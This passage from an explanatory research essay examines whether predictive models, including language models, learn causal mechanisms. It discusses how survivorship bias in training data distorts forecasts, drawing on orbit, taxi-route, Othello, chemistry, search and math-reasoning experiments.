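Here d is the average difference in ratings that the researcher wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across pairs. If s is 1 point, 13 pairs are enough to detect a difference as large as the 0.78 points found in people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes 196 pairs. A trial run with about 30 pairs would give a rough estimate of s.

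Each pair must be a different story, since asking about the ice-cream maker 196 times would show only how the model judges ice-cream makers. Other stories could involve a farmer who plants before an uncertain rainy season or a shipping firm that buys fuel before a price change. With 196 pairs, the margin of error would be about 0.14 points, so finding no average difference would rule out a bias as large as the one in people, but not a very small one.

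## Testing whether an accurate predictor has learned the mechanism

Editing a story can show whether a model follows the causes stated in it. It is harder to find out whether a model trained only on outcomes has learned the process that produced them. Accurate forecasts don't show that it has, because several rules can fit the same outcomes and give different predictions only when conditions change.

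Testing a model only on the Sun's planets, for example, cannot show whether it has learned Johannes Kepler's rule for orbits or Isaac Newton's law of gravity, because both give the same answers there. Kepler found that the square of a planet's year, measured in Earth years, equals the cube of its distance from the Sun, measured in multiples of Earth's distance. A planet at distance 4 therefore takes 8 years to go round the Sun. Newton's law also divides the cube by the mass of the star, counting the Sun as 1, so a planet at distance 4 from a star four times as heavy as the Sun takes only 4 years.

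Researchers can find out by creating a simulated world whose law they know:

1. Generate outcomes from the law and train a model to predict them.
2. Check that the model predicts new outcomes well.
3. Give the model a few examples of a new task whose answers follow from the law.
4. Compare its other answers on that task with the ones the law gives.

### Predicting orbits and forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go. When predicting one step ahead on new solar systems, the transformer had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays still.

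The researchers then trained the model further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger test on simulated solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five formulas did not include distance.

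To check that the task was possible, the researchers repeated it with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression then found Newton's law in all five samples. But the simple method had an easier task than the transformer, which had to infer the masses from the orbits. Symbolic regression also returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly error. The five strange formulas therefore show that the transformer predicted forces badly, but they are weak evidence that it had learned five different laws.

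Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) whose training data almost certainly included Newton's law. The prompt gave a planet's positions in each of five solar systems and the force at 10 of 450 points, but did not label the numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor, possibly because the models did not identify what the numbers were. Newer models might do better.

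### The inductive-bias probe

A few examples usually fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of those rules rather than others. Vafa and colleagues' inductive-bias probe tests whether a model tends to learn rules based on the true state of the world, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. For a planet orbiting a star, these facts are the position, velocity and mass of each body, and for a board game they are the positions of the pieces.

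In the simplest version of the probe, the researchers use Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on a board. They randomly label each board position 0 or 1, train a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples, and have it label new sequences of moves. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. Sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same label, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

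The probe gives a score for each of these properties, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both scores matter because a model that gave every sequence the same label would do perfectly on the first property and fail on the second.

A transformer trained on Othello games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same network without any training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves did not give the model a useful tendency to favor rules based on the board.

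But learning to predict moves did help with other tasks. When the researchers trained both networks to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the one that had learned from games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about the board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group together boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they were different. This makes sense for a model trained to predict the next move. Similarly, training on text may do little to teach a language model to distinguish a lucky founder from a skilled one if journalists write the same things about both.

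### Replies about the orbit model

Two studies from 2026 offer different explanations of why the orbit model failed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, but calculating gravity requires accurate distances.

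Liu and colleagues trained new models on exact coordinates, with some random noise to make the models more robust, and varied how many past positions the models could see. They then tried to recover physical quantities from each model's internal activity with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. The table shows how well the probes recovered these quantities, where 1 is perfect.

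| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models with a short history calculated forces, as Newton would, while those with a long history fitted ellipses, as Kepler would. The ellipse-fitting models made better forecasts because their method was less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the most accurate model would therefore have chosen one that had learned the mechanism less well.

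Finding the force inside a model is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the time between positions is short, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, to predict the next one. The probe's success confirms that the model does this calculation, but not that it could use gravity to solve a different problem.

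Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test destroyed what the model had learned about physics. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe without changing the model. The probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true forces in unfamiliar solar systems. After further training on forces, the model's predictions correlated at only 0.05. Every example in this training had a star of the same mass, and the training weakened the model's information about speed and distance.

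When Internò and colleagues looked for a formula in the probe's estimates, they found a term that falls with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law, plus another term that isn't in the law. The model had evidently learned something about forces from orbits, though not the exact law. Both results can be right, because Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model would use such knowledge when it learned a new task, and found that it did not. More varied examples might have helped the model keep what it had learned.

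### Taxi routes and detours

Some of the same researchers had already found that a model can make accurate predictions about a simulated world without learning its structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each set of directions listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". The models never saw a map.

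The models almost always predicted a legal turn. One model was trained on shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible. But predicting legal moves can be easy. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random without looking at the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

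To test the models more thoroughly, the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked least likely. The destination always remained reachable. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
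| Nearly shortest | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data had about 40 turns on average, so changing 1% of turns would affect about a third of routes. The share of valid routes also fell by a third, which suggests that the model failed at almost every detour.

Like success stories, the shortest routes never show what to do after a bad turn. Random routes cover many more situations, and the model trained on them handled detours much better. It was also trained on more data, 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million shortest ones, so variety may not explain the whole difference. But the model trained on 31 million nearly shortest routes did no better than the one trained on shortest routes. In Othello, a model trained on artificial games also handled detours well, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

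If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be legal afterwards. On a test of whether models' predictions followed this rule, even the model trained on random routes scored only 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.10 for the model trained on shortest routes. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-route model's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

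### Maps inside the models

The strongest evidence that predictors can learn more than surface patterns comes from studying their internal activity. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue lists of Othello moves. Although the model had never seen a board, the researchers could use a probe to work out the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they edited that activity to match a different board, the model's predictions changed accordingly. The edits showed that the model used its representation of the board to predict moves. The probe alone could not have shown this, because a probe can find information that a model never uses.

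In a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that Othello-GPT represents each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Using this representation, they could control the model's behaviour by adding and subtracting vectors. These findings are compatible with the low scores on the inductive-bias probe, because a model may use its representation of the board to choose moves without relying on it when learning a new task from 100 examples.

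Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the taxi model trained on random routes. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they edited its activity to place the taxi at a different intersection. In one set of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% after random edits.

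Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model represents the street map well but sometimes loses track of its current position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of its internal activity, so the signal for one can interfere with the signal for another. This happens most on long rides when the destination is still far away, a situation that was rare in training. When the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the model's success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

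This challenges the earlier conclusion about the model trained on random routes but supports it for the others. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. But the choice of measure matters, since a different probe in the 2024 study found the taxi's location in over 90% of examples for both kinds of model.

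### What successful agents must have learned

Two theorems prove that sufficiently good performance requires a model of the world, but they concern agents, which choose actions, rather than predictors.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt show that if an agent makes nearly the best decision after each of a wide range of interventions in its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment.

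For example, expanding production is worthwhile for the ice-cream maker described earlier only if the chance of a warm summer is above 40%. Suppose someone leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise forces the summer to be cool. If an agent that always decides correctly starts to expand once q reaches two-thirds, the natural chance of a warm summer is 0.4 ÷ (2/3) = 60%. Repeating this with other interventions would reveal more about the environment.

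The theorem assumes the agent learns what each intervention was, and the interventions cover all the variables that matter. The agent's decision must not affect the other causes of its success, just as the ice-cream maker can't change the weather. The best decision must also depend on the circumstances, because otherwise the agent could succeed by always doing the same thing, without knowing anything.

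*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt, is about agents that pursue goals. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. If such an agent achieves a wide range of long goals nearly as often as possible, we can work out from its choices approximately how likely each action is to lead to each result.

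For example, we could let the agent choose between the goal of getting a certain result at most 30 times in 100 attempts and the goal of getting it more than 30 times. We can then estimate the probability of the result by varying the threshold of 30 and seeing where the agent's choice changes. Longer goals allow better estimates. The theorem guarantees a model that predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, which is less than a full causal account of the environment. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that can see only part of their environment.

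A language model that has only been pretrained doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. It takes no actions, and it is trained only to predict the next token in text from the usual sources. Even a model that adapted well to changes in what newspapers print might have learned how newspapers work rather than how firms succeed.

A chatbot that uses tools can be an agent, but the theorems apply only if it performs nearly as well as possible across many interventions or long goals, which would have to be tested. Such performance is possible in principle, since Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned to experiment in a small world just by predicting an expert's actions.

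Success at a single task does not show that a system has learned the mechanism. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) studied leading systems that predict the results of actions in a compressed internal form. It compared these predictions with the actual results of the same actions and found that none of the systems solved its task by faithfully modelling its environment.

### From simulated worlds to ordinary text

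The orbit and taxi experiments depend on knowing the law or the map. Nobody knows the law that determines which firms succeed, so a researcher can't check a model's answers against it. Randomised trials can supply some answers to check against, as in Vivalt's test of forecasts of treatment effects. Predicting the effects of many different interventions, in places and populations unlike those in the training text, would be better evidence that a model has learned causes than predicting which firms appear in the news.

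A researcher who doesn't know the true law can still test whether a model is consistent. The researcher could write two stories in which a firm reaches the same position by different routes, then check whether the model gives the firm the same chance of success in both. The stories would have to state everything relevant, because otherwise the firm's history could be legitimate evidence about its managers or products. A model could pass this test and still be wrong, since it might consistently apply a false rule it had learned from press coverage that favors bold winners.

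Adding missing failures to the training text would not guarantee that a model learned the mechanism either. Vafa and colleagues did not filter the simulated solar systems by outcome, so the orbit model's training data had no survivorship bias, but the model still failed to apply Newton's law to a new task.

Selection makes the problem worse when it removes the cases that would distinguish one rule from another. If a record included only stars with the same mass as the Sun, Kepler's and Newton's rules would fit it equally well. In the earlier register of 1,000 firms, the 100 bold firms without rich investors help separate the effect of boldness from that of investors. But 98 of them failed, so a press that covered 60% of successes and 2% of failures would cover only about three of the 100.

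## Training with the failures put back

A model that overestimates the chance of success may have learned to do so from its training text, but post-training or the wording of the questions could have the same effect. The most direct way to find out is to train one model on the usual selected record and another on the same record with the missing cases put back, keeping everything else the same, including the network's design and any post-training. A consistent difference between the two models must then come from the added cases.

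The added cases could still help for reasons unrelated to selection. They make the training set larger, and a model learns about drugs as well as failure from accounts of failed drug trials, so the researcher needs more than two groups.

| Training text | Reason for the group |
|---|---|
| Selected record | Starting point |
| Selected record plus missing cases | Measures the effect of restoring them |
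| Selected record plus an equal amount of unrelated text | Shows whether any extra text helps |
| Selected record plus an equal amount of new text about cases already covered | Shows whether extra text on the subject helps |
| Selected record plus missing cases with shuffled outcomes | Shows whether the outcomes matter |

Each group needs several training runs with different random starting values, because two models trained on the same text can also differ by chance.

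The researcher must restore missing successes as well as missing failures. The press that ignores strategy covered 60 of the 100 successful firms. Adding every missing failure to its record would lower the success rate from 77% to 6%, which is below the true 10%. For the press that prefers bold winners, adding every missing failure would give 45 successes among 495 bold firms (9%) and 15 among 465 cautious ones (3%). Boldness would still falsely appear to triple the odds of success, because the cautious successes that reporters ignored would still be missing.

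### Failed reactions in chemistry

Chemistry suits this kind of experiment because laboratories produce many failures and a chemist can write a reaction as a line of text. In a 2016 *Nature* paper, Raccuglia and colleagues used failed syntheses from old laboratory notebooks to train a model that was better than human intuition at predicting which new reactions would work.

Notebooks contain only the reactions that chemists chose to try. Xiwen Jia and colleagues (2019) found that 17% of the amines, a class of ingredients, appeared in 79% of the reported compounds of one type. When they ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen conditions, an ingredient's popularity was unrelated to its success. Models trained on random experiments also did better than models trained on a larger set of experiments that people had chosen. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled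 Learning* describes a similar preference for familiar conditions in organic chemistry, which makes sense for a chemist who wants a reaction to work.

Records with many failures can be biased in the opposite direction. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 experiments, but most involve difficult reactions that chemists submitted after their own first attempts had failed. Easy reactions are underrepresented, so standard methods may look worse than they are.

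Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, tested whether failures could improve a language model for chemistry. They started with a transformer trained on about 396,000 examples from US patents to predict the products of reactions. They then trained it further to predict where a halogen atom, such as bromine, would attach to a ring-shaped molecule.

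The extra training set had 220 successful reactions and 748 failures. The researchers generated the failures by moving the halogen atom to a wrong position, rather than taking them from a laboratory. In one version, they kept only 22 of the successes, to imitate a field where successes are rare.

They used the failures to train a separate classifier to tell successful reactions from failed ones. The language model then predicted products, and the classifier rewarded the predictions it classified as successful. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. For comparison, the researchers trained the language model directly on the successes alone. The table gives the model's accuracy on 164 new successful reactions, averaged over five ways of dividing the data.

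| Successes in the training set | Direct training on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |

With 22 successes in the training data, the method that used failures did better by 3.6 percentage points, or about six of the 164 reactions. With 220 successes, training on successes alone did better by 5.3 points. IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* reports that the model was more accurate when it learned from both successes and failures, but for these reactions that was true only when successes were scarce.

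The two methods differ in more than their use of failures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adding failures. A better comparison would use the same reinforcement learning with the failures removed or replaced by random ones. The generated failures may also have been unusually informative. The researchers removed 198 successes but kept all the failures, so the classifier could probably learn where the halogen does not attach in molecules whose correct products were missing. A chemist would usually learn this by running the reaction, which would also show where the halogen does attach.

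Toniato and colleagues found smaller gains on real laboratory results, where they counted a reaction as successful if its yield was above 1%. With a tenth of the successes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the cases used to choose the settings. On separate test cases, where the model could make ten guesses, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.1%. With all the successes, it rose from 87.7% to 89.1%. Here the reinforcement learning came after direct training, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

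In both experiments, the language model learned from the classifier's rewards and never learned to write accounts of failures. The results therefore do not show the effect of adding such accounts to pretraining text.

### Search questions without answers

A study of search models changed the selection itself. MS MARCO is a large collection of questions and web passages for training and testing these models. For each question, annotators usually saw ten passages that a single search system had found. If none contained an answer, the question was left out of the data for ranking passages. This removed 38% of the training questions and 45% of the development questions, which researchers use for testing.

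Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, inspected 150 of the discarded questions and found only four that were unclear or impossible to answer. They then tried four other search methods on 50 of the reasonable questions, and each method found an answer to between 56% and 68% of them in its first ten passages. The filter also changed the mix of questions, removing 28% of questions about places but 47% of those asking for a description.

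Labelling all the discarded questions would have been very expensive, so Gupta and MacAvaney made the filter stricter instead. They kept only training examples whose answers appeared in the first passage shown to the annotators, or in the first five, and trained a search model called monoT5 on each set. Compared with a model trained on all the available data, these models performed up to 9.9% worse on questions with more complete annotations and up to 3.5% worse on a different collection of documents.

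For the full training set, Gupta and MacAvaney used a version of monoT5 that its developers had already trained, so other differences in training may have contributed to the result. They also had to assume that, because removing questions did harm, restoring them would help. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of filter can weaken a model even on a new collection, but it tested finding passages, not learning causes.

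### Training only on correct answers

Developers also create selected records during post-training. To improve a model's reasoning, they may have it attempt many problems and then train it on the solutions that reach the right answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of this method. GPT-J wrote an explanation and an answer for each question. The researchers discarded the explanations that led to wrong answers, trained the original model on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model.

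The filter was useful. On common-sense questions with five options, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training to give answers directly and 68.8% after training on the surviving explanations. But the filter also keeps explanations that reached the right answer by luck. If a model reasons well on 400 of 1,000 such questions and guesses on the other 600, it will get about 120 of the guesses right. The filter then keeps 520 explanations, and 23% of them came from guesses. With yes-or-no questions, about 300 guesses would be right, and 43% of the surviving explanations would come from guesses.

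Zelikman and colleagues saw this problem when they had the model produce more varied attempts. More of its right answers came from bad reasoning, and the models trained on them did worse.

STaR also adds hindsight to the training data. When GPT-J got a question wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked for an explanation. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model on the explanation as if it had been written without knowing the answer.

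This raised accuracy on the common-sense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, so hindsight in training text doesn't necessarily make a model's answers worse. On school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the explanations were sound, and in some of them the model simply claimed that the question implied the answer.

### Finding the wrong step

A correct answer in mathematics is better evidence of a good method than a profit is of a good business strategy, because a profit can depend on the weather. Even so, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that training only on correct answers can do harm. They first trained models with 7 billion parameters on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Further training on correct solutions that the models had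 written themselves worked as well as doubling the original data.

But when Setlur and colleagues kept the same problems and added more correct solutions, the improvement eventually stopped, and performance on school-level problems got worse. They suspected that some solutions reached the right answer despite containing wrong or irrelevant steps. A model trained on such a solution may learn to treat a useless step as the reason for the good step that follows, just as a reader might credit a founder's short meetings for the founder's success.

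To test this, researchers inserted bad steps into solutions that still ended with the right answer. Training on these solutions made the model worse than before.

They then tried including wrong solutions. The simplest method, which trains a model to prefer a correct solution over a wrong one, brought no improvement. It encourages every step in the correct solution and discourages every step in the wrong one, including steps that were fine. The researchers needed to find where each wrong solution went wrong, so they had the model finish it several times from each step and counted how often it reached the right answer. The effect of a step is

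effect = success rate after the step − success rate before it

If 60% of attempts succeed from the point before a step and 10% succeed after it, the step lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points. Setlur and colleagues, in most of their experiments, simply looked for the first step with the lowest success rate after it and trained the model to avoid the wrong solution up to that point. This worked as well as training on eight times as much of the original data.

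Rerunning a solution with and without a step tests what that step causes. This method can't find the causes of most failures that people write about, such as a company's bankruptcy, because nobody can repeatedly rerun events from the day before a decision.

### Models trained on wrong solutions

Later studies found that wrong solutions can help even if nobody marks the mistakes. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate either correct or incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, using balanced sets. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics and on general reasoning, which the extra training did not cover.

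| Extra training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 53.2 |
| Correct solutions | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| Incorrect solutions | 63.8 | 75.8 |
| Both | 67.4 | 76.7 |

Across five models, training on incorrect solutions led to general reasoning scores 12 points higher than training on correct ones. Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions are more varied and keep a model from relying on a few familiar patterns. When they trained models on general knowledge questions instead and tested them on mathematics, the advantage was only 2 points.

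Many of the solutions labeled incorrect may have contained good reasoning. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in 3,660 of the mathematics solutions, and it put 2,599 (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System". The name suggests that the marking may often have been wrong.

Other studies also found large gains from training on wrong solutions. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained only on correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers two reasons for such gains. Solutions written by a language model resemble what another model would write, which makes them easier to learn from than human solutions. Solutions with wrong answers also often contain many correct steps.

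These results suggest that a model trained on text with added failures may improve because the new text contains useful reasoning or is easy to learn from, even if the model learns nothing about why attempts fail. The groups with extra text on the same subject and with shuffled outcomes would help detect this.

The type of failure matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that models trained with wrong solutions added in simple ways often did worse than models trained by reinforcement learning without them. Plausible solutions with subtle mistakes worked better, because the model had to distinguish sound reasoning from reasoning that only looks sound.

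### Why a failure needs an explanation

A failure often contains less information than a success. If a recipe has ten steps that must all go right, and a cook has a 90% chance of getting each one right, a successful cake shows that the cook got every step right. A failed cake raises the chance that the cook made a mistake in, say, the fourth step only from 10% to 15%. A list of a thousand failed cakes would show how often cakes fail, but not how to bake a good one.

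Two attempts that differ in only one step are much more informative. If a cake fails at one temperature and an otherwise identical cake succeeds at another, the temperature is probably the reason. Toniato and colleagues generated failures that came close to this, because each differed from a success only in the position of one atom. Such pairs were rare in their laboratory data, where only nine of 130 high-yield products had a low-yield alternative from the same ingredients.

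A written explanation can also help, but its author usually knows the outcome. After a bankruptcy, the founder and the investors may blame each other. Lee, who proposed sorting failures by cause, acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people can do this consistently or whether it helps a model.

### Remedies for the written record

Publishing null results would correct the record at its source, but slowly. Suppose a field has 1,000 published studies, 90% of them positive, and begins to publish every new study. If researchers complete 100 studies a year and 45% are positive, then after ten years 1,350 of the field's 2,000 published studies, or 68%, will be positive. A language model trained on all of them would still learn from too many successes.

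Researchers also need a reason to write up their failures. Mara Graziani, who led the chemistry study, told IBM Research that chemists already accept the value of negative results but have few places to publish them. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests incentives for publishing them and electronic notebooks that store all of a laboratory's data systematically. Without such records, researchers may have to repeat the experiments. Failed attempts to make a material usually go unreported, so Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019) reconstructed a typical series of them for one material in *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*.

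A model can also search for reports of failures when someone asks it a question, which avoids retraining. Lee argues that this makes failures more worth publishing, because finding a relevant one used to take more effort than trying the idea again, whereas a language model can search thousands of reports in seconds. Lee has no data on whether such searches help. The closest evidence comes from the CT Open tests, in which information about similar completed trials brought small and inconsistent gains.

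Searching has two other weaknesses. A model that searches for failed attempts will find them, and unless it also learns how many people tried the idea, it could conclude that the idea never works. The model may also be unable to tell when it should search. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that standard ways of estimating uncertainty can't identify predictions that are unreliable because of missing training examples.

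If the base rate is known, stating it in the prompt is the easiest remedy, but the model has to use it correctly. In the earlier case, 20% of bold firms and 10% of cautious ones succeed, for an overall rate of 15%. A model trained on press coverage that ignores strategy gives a bold firm an 88% chance, or odds of 7.5 to 1. To correct for the coverage, it should divide those odds by 30, which gives 1 to 4, or 20%. If it instead averaged 88% with the stated 15%, it would answer 52%.

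When the press prefers to report on bold winners, its coverage makes boldness look more advantageous than it is. Even a perfect adjustment would not remove this bias, and neither would training on cases from that press with a proper scoring rule.

### An experiment on ordinary text

None of these experiments pretrained a language model on ordinary text with and without the missing cases, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so. Such an experiment need not be prohibitively expensive. Yan and colleagues trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models to study lookahead bias, and a similar set could test survivorship bias.

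Clinical trials would be a good subject because some have results in a registry but never appear in a journal. A researcher could choose 200 diseases and randomly split them into two equal groups. For one group, the researcher would add accounts of the trials missing from journals to the training text, and for the other, an equal amount of new text about trials that journals had already covered. The researcher would then train one model on all of it, so the model's design and training would be the same for both groups.

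What the model learns about failure in one disease might also change its forecasts for other diseases, which would hide part of the effect. The researcher should therefore also train models without any of the restored trials, and give one of them the same amount of unrelated text instead.

The added accounts must have the same style whether a trial succeeded or failed. Otherwise, the model could learn to predict failure from the style. Each account should also begin with the trial's original plan and give the result at the end, so that correcting for survivorship does not introduce hindsight.

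The amount of added text also matters. Ten thousand accounts of 1,000 tokens each would make up only 0.01% of a training set of 100 billion tokens. If they had no effect, the model might have seen too few of them. Repeating the experiment with smaller training sets, or with several versions of each account, would show whether a larger share makes a difference.

The researcher would test each model before post-training, on every trial that began in a later period, including those that stopped early. The test should measure all three errors. It would compare the model's average forecast with the true success rate, check its comparisons between treatments against the results of randomised trials, and use edited stories to test its explanations.

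If forecasts became less optimistic only for the diseases with restored trials, the missing trials would be a cause of the optimism. If forecasts improved equally for diseases with and without restored trials, the researcher would need the separately trained models to tell whether the restored failures had affected every disease or any extra text about trials would have helped. Forecasts might also improve while comparisons between treatments stayed the same, as the odds formula predicts if journals select trials by outcome alone.
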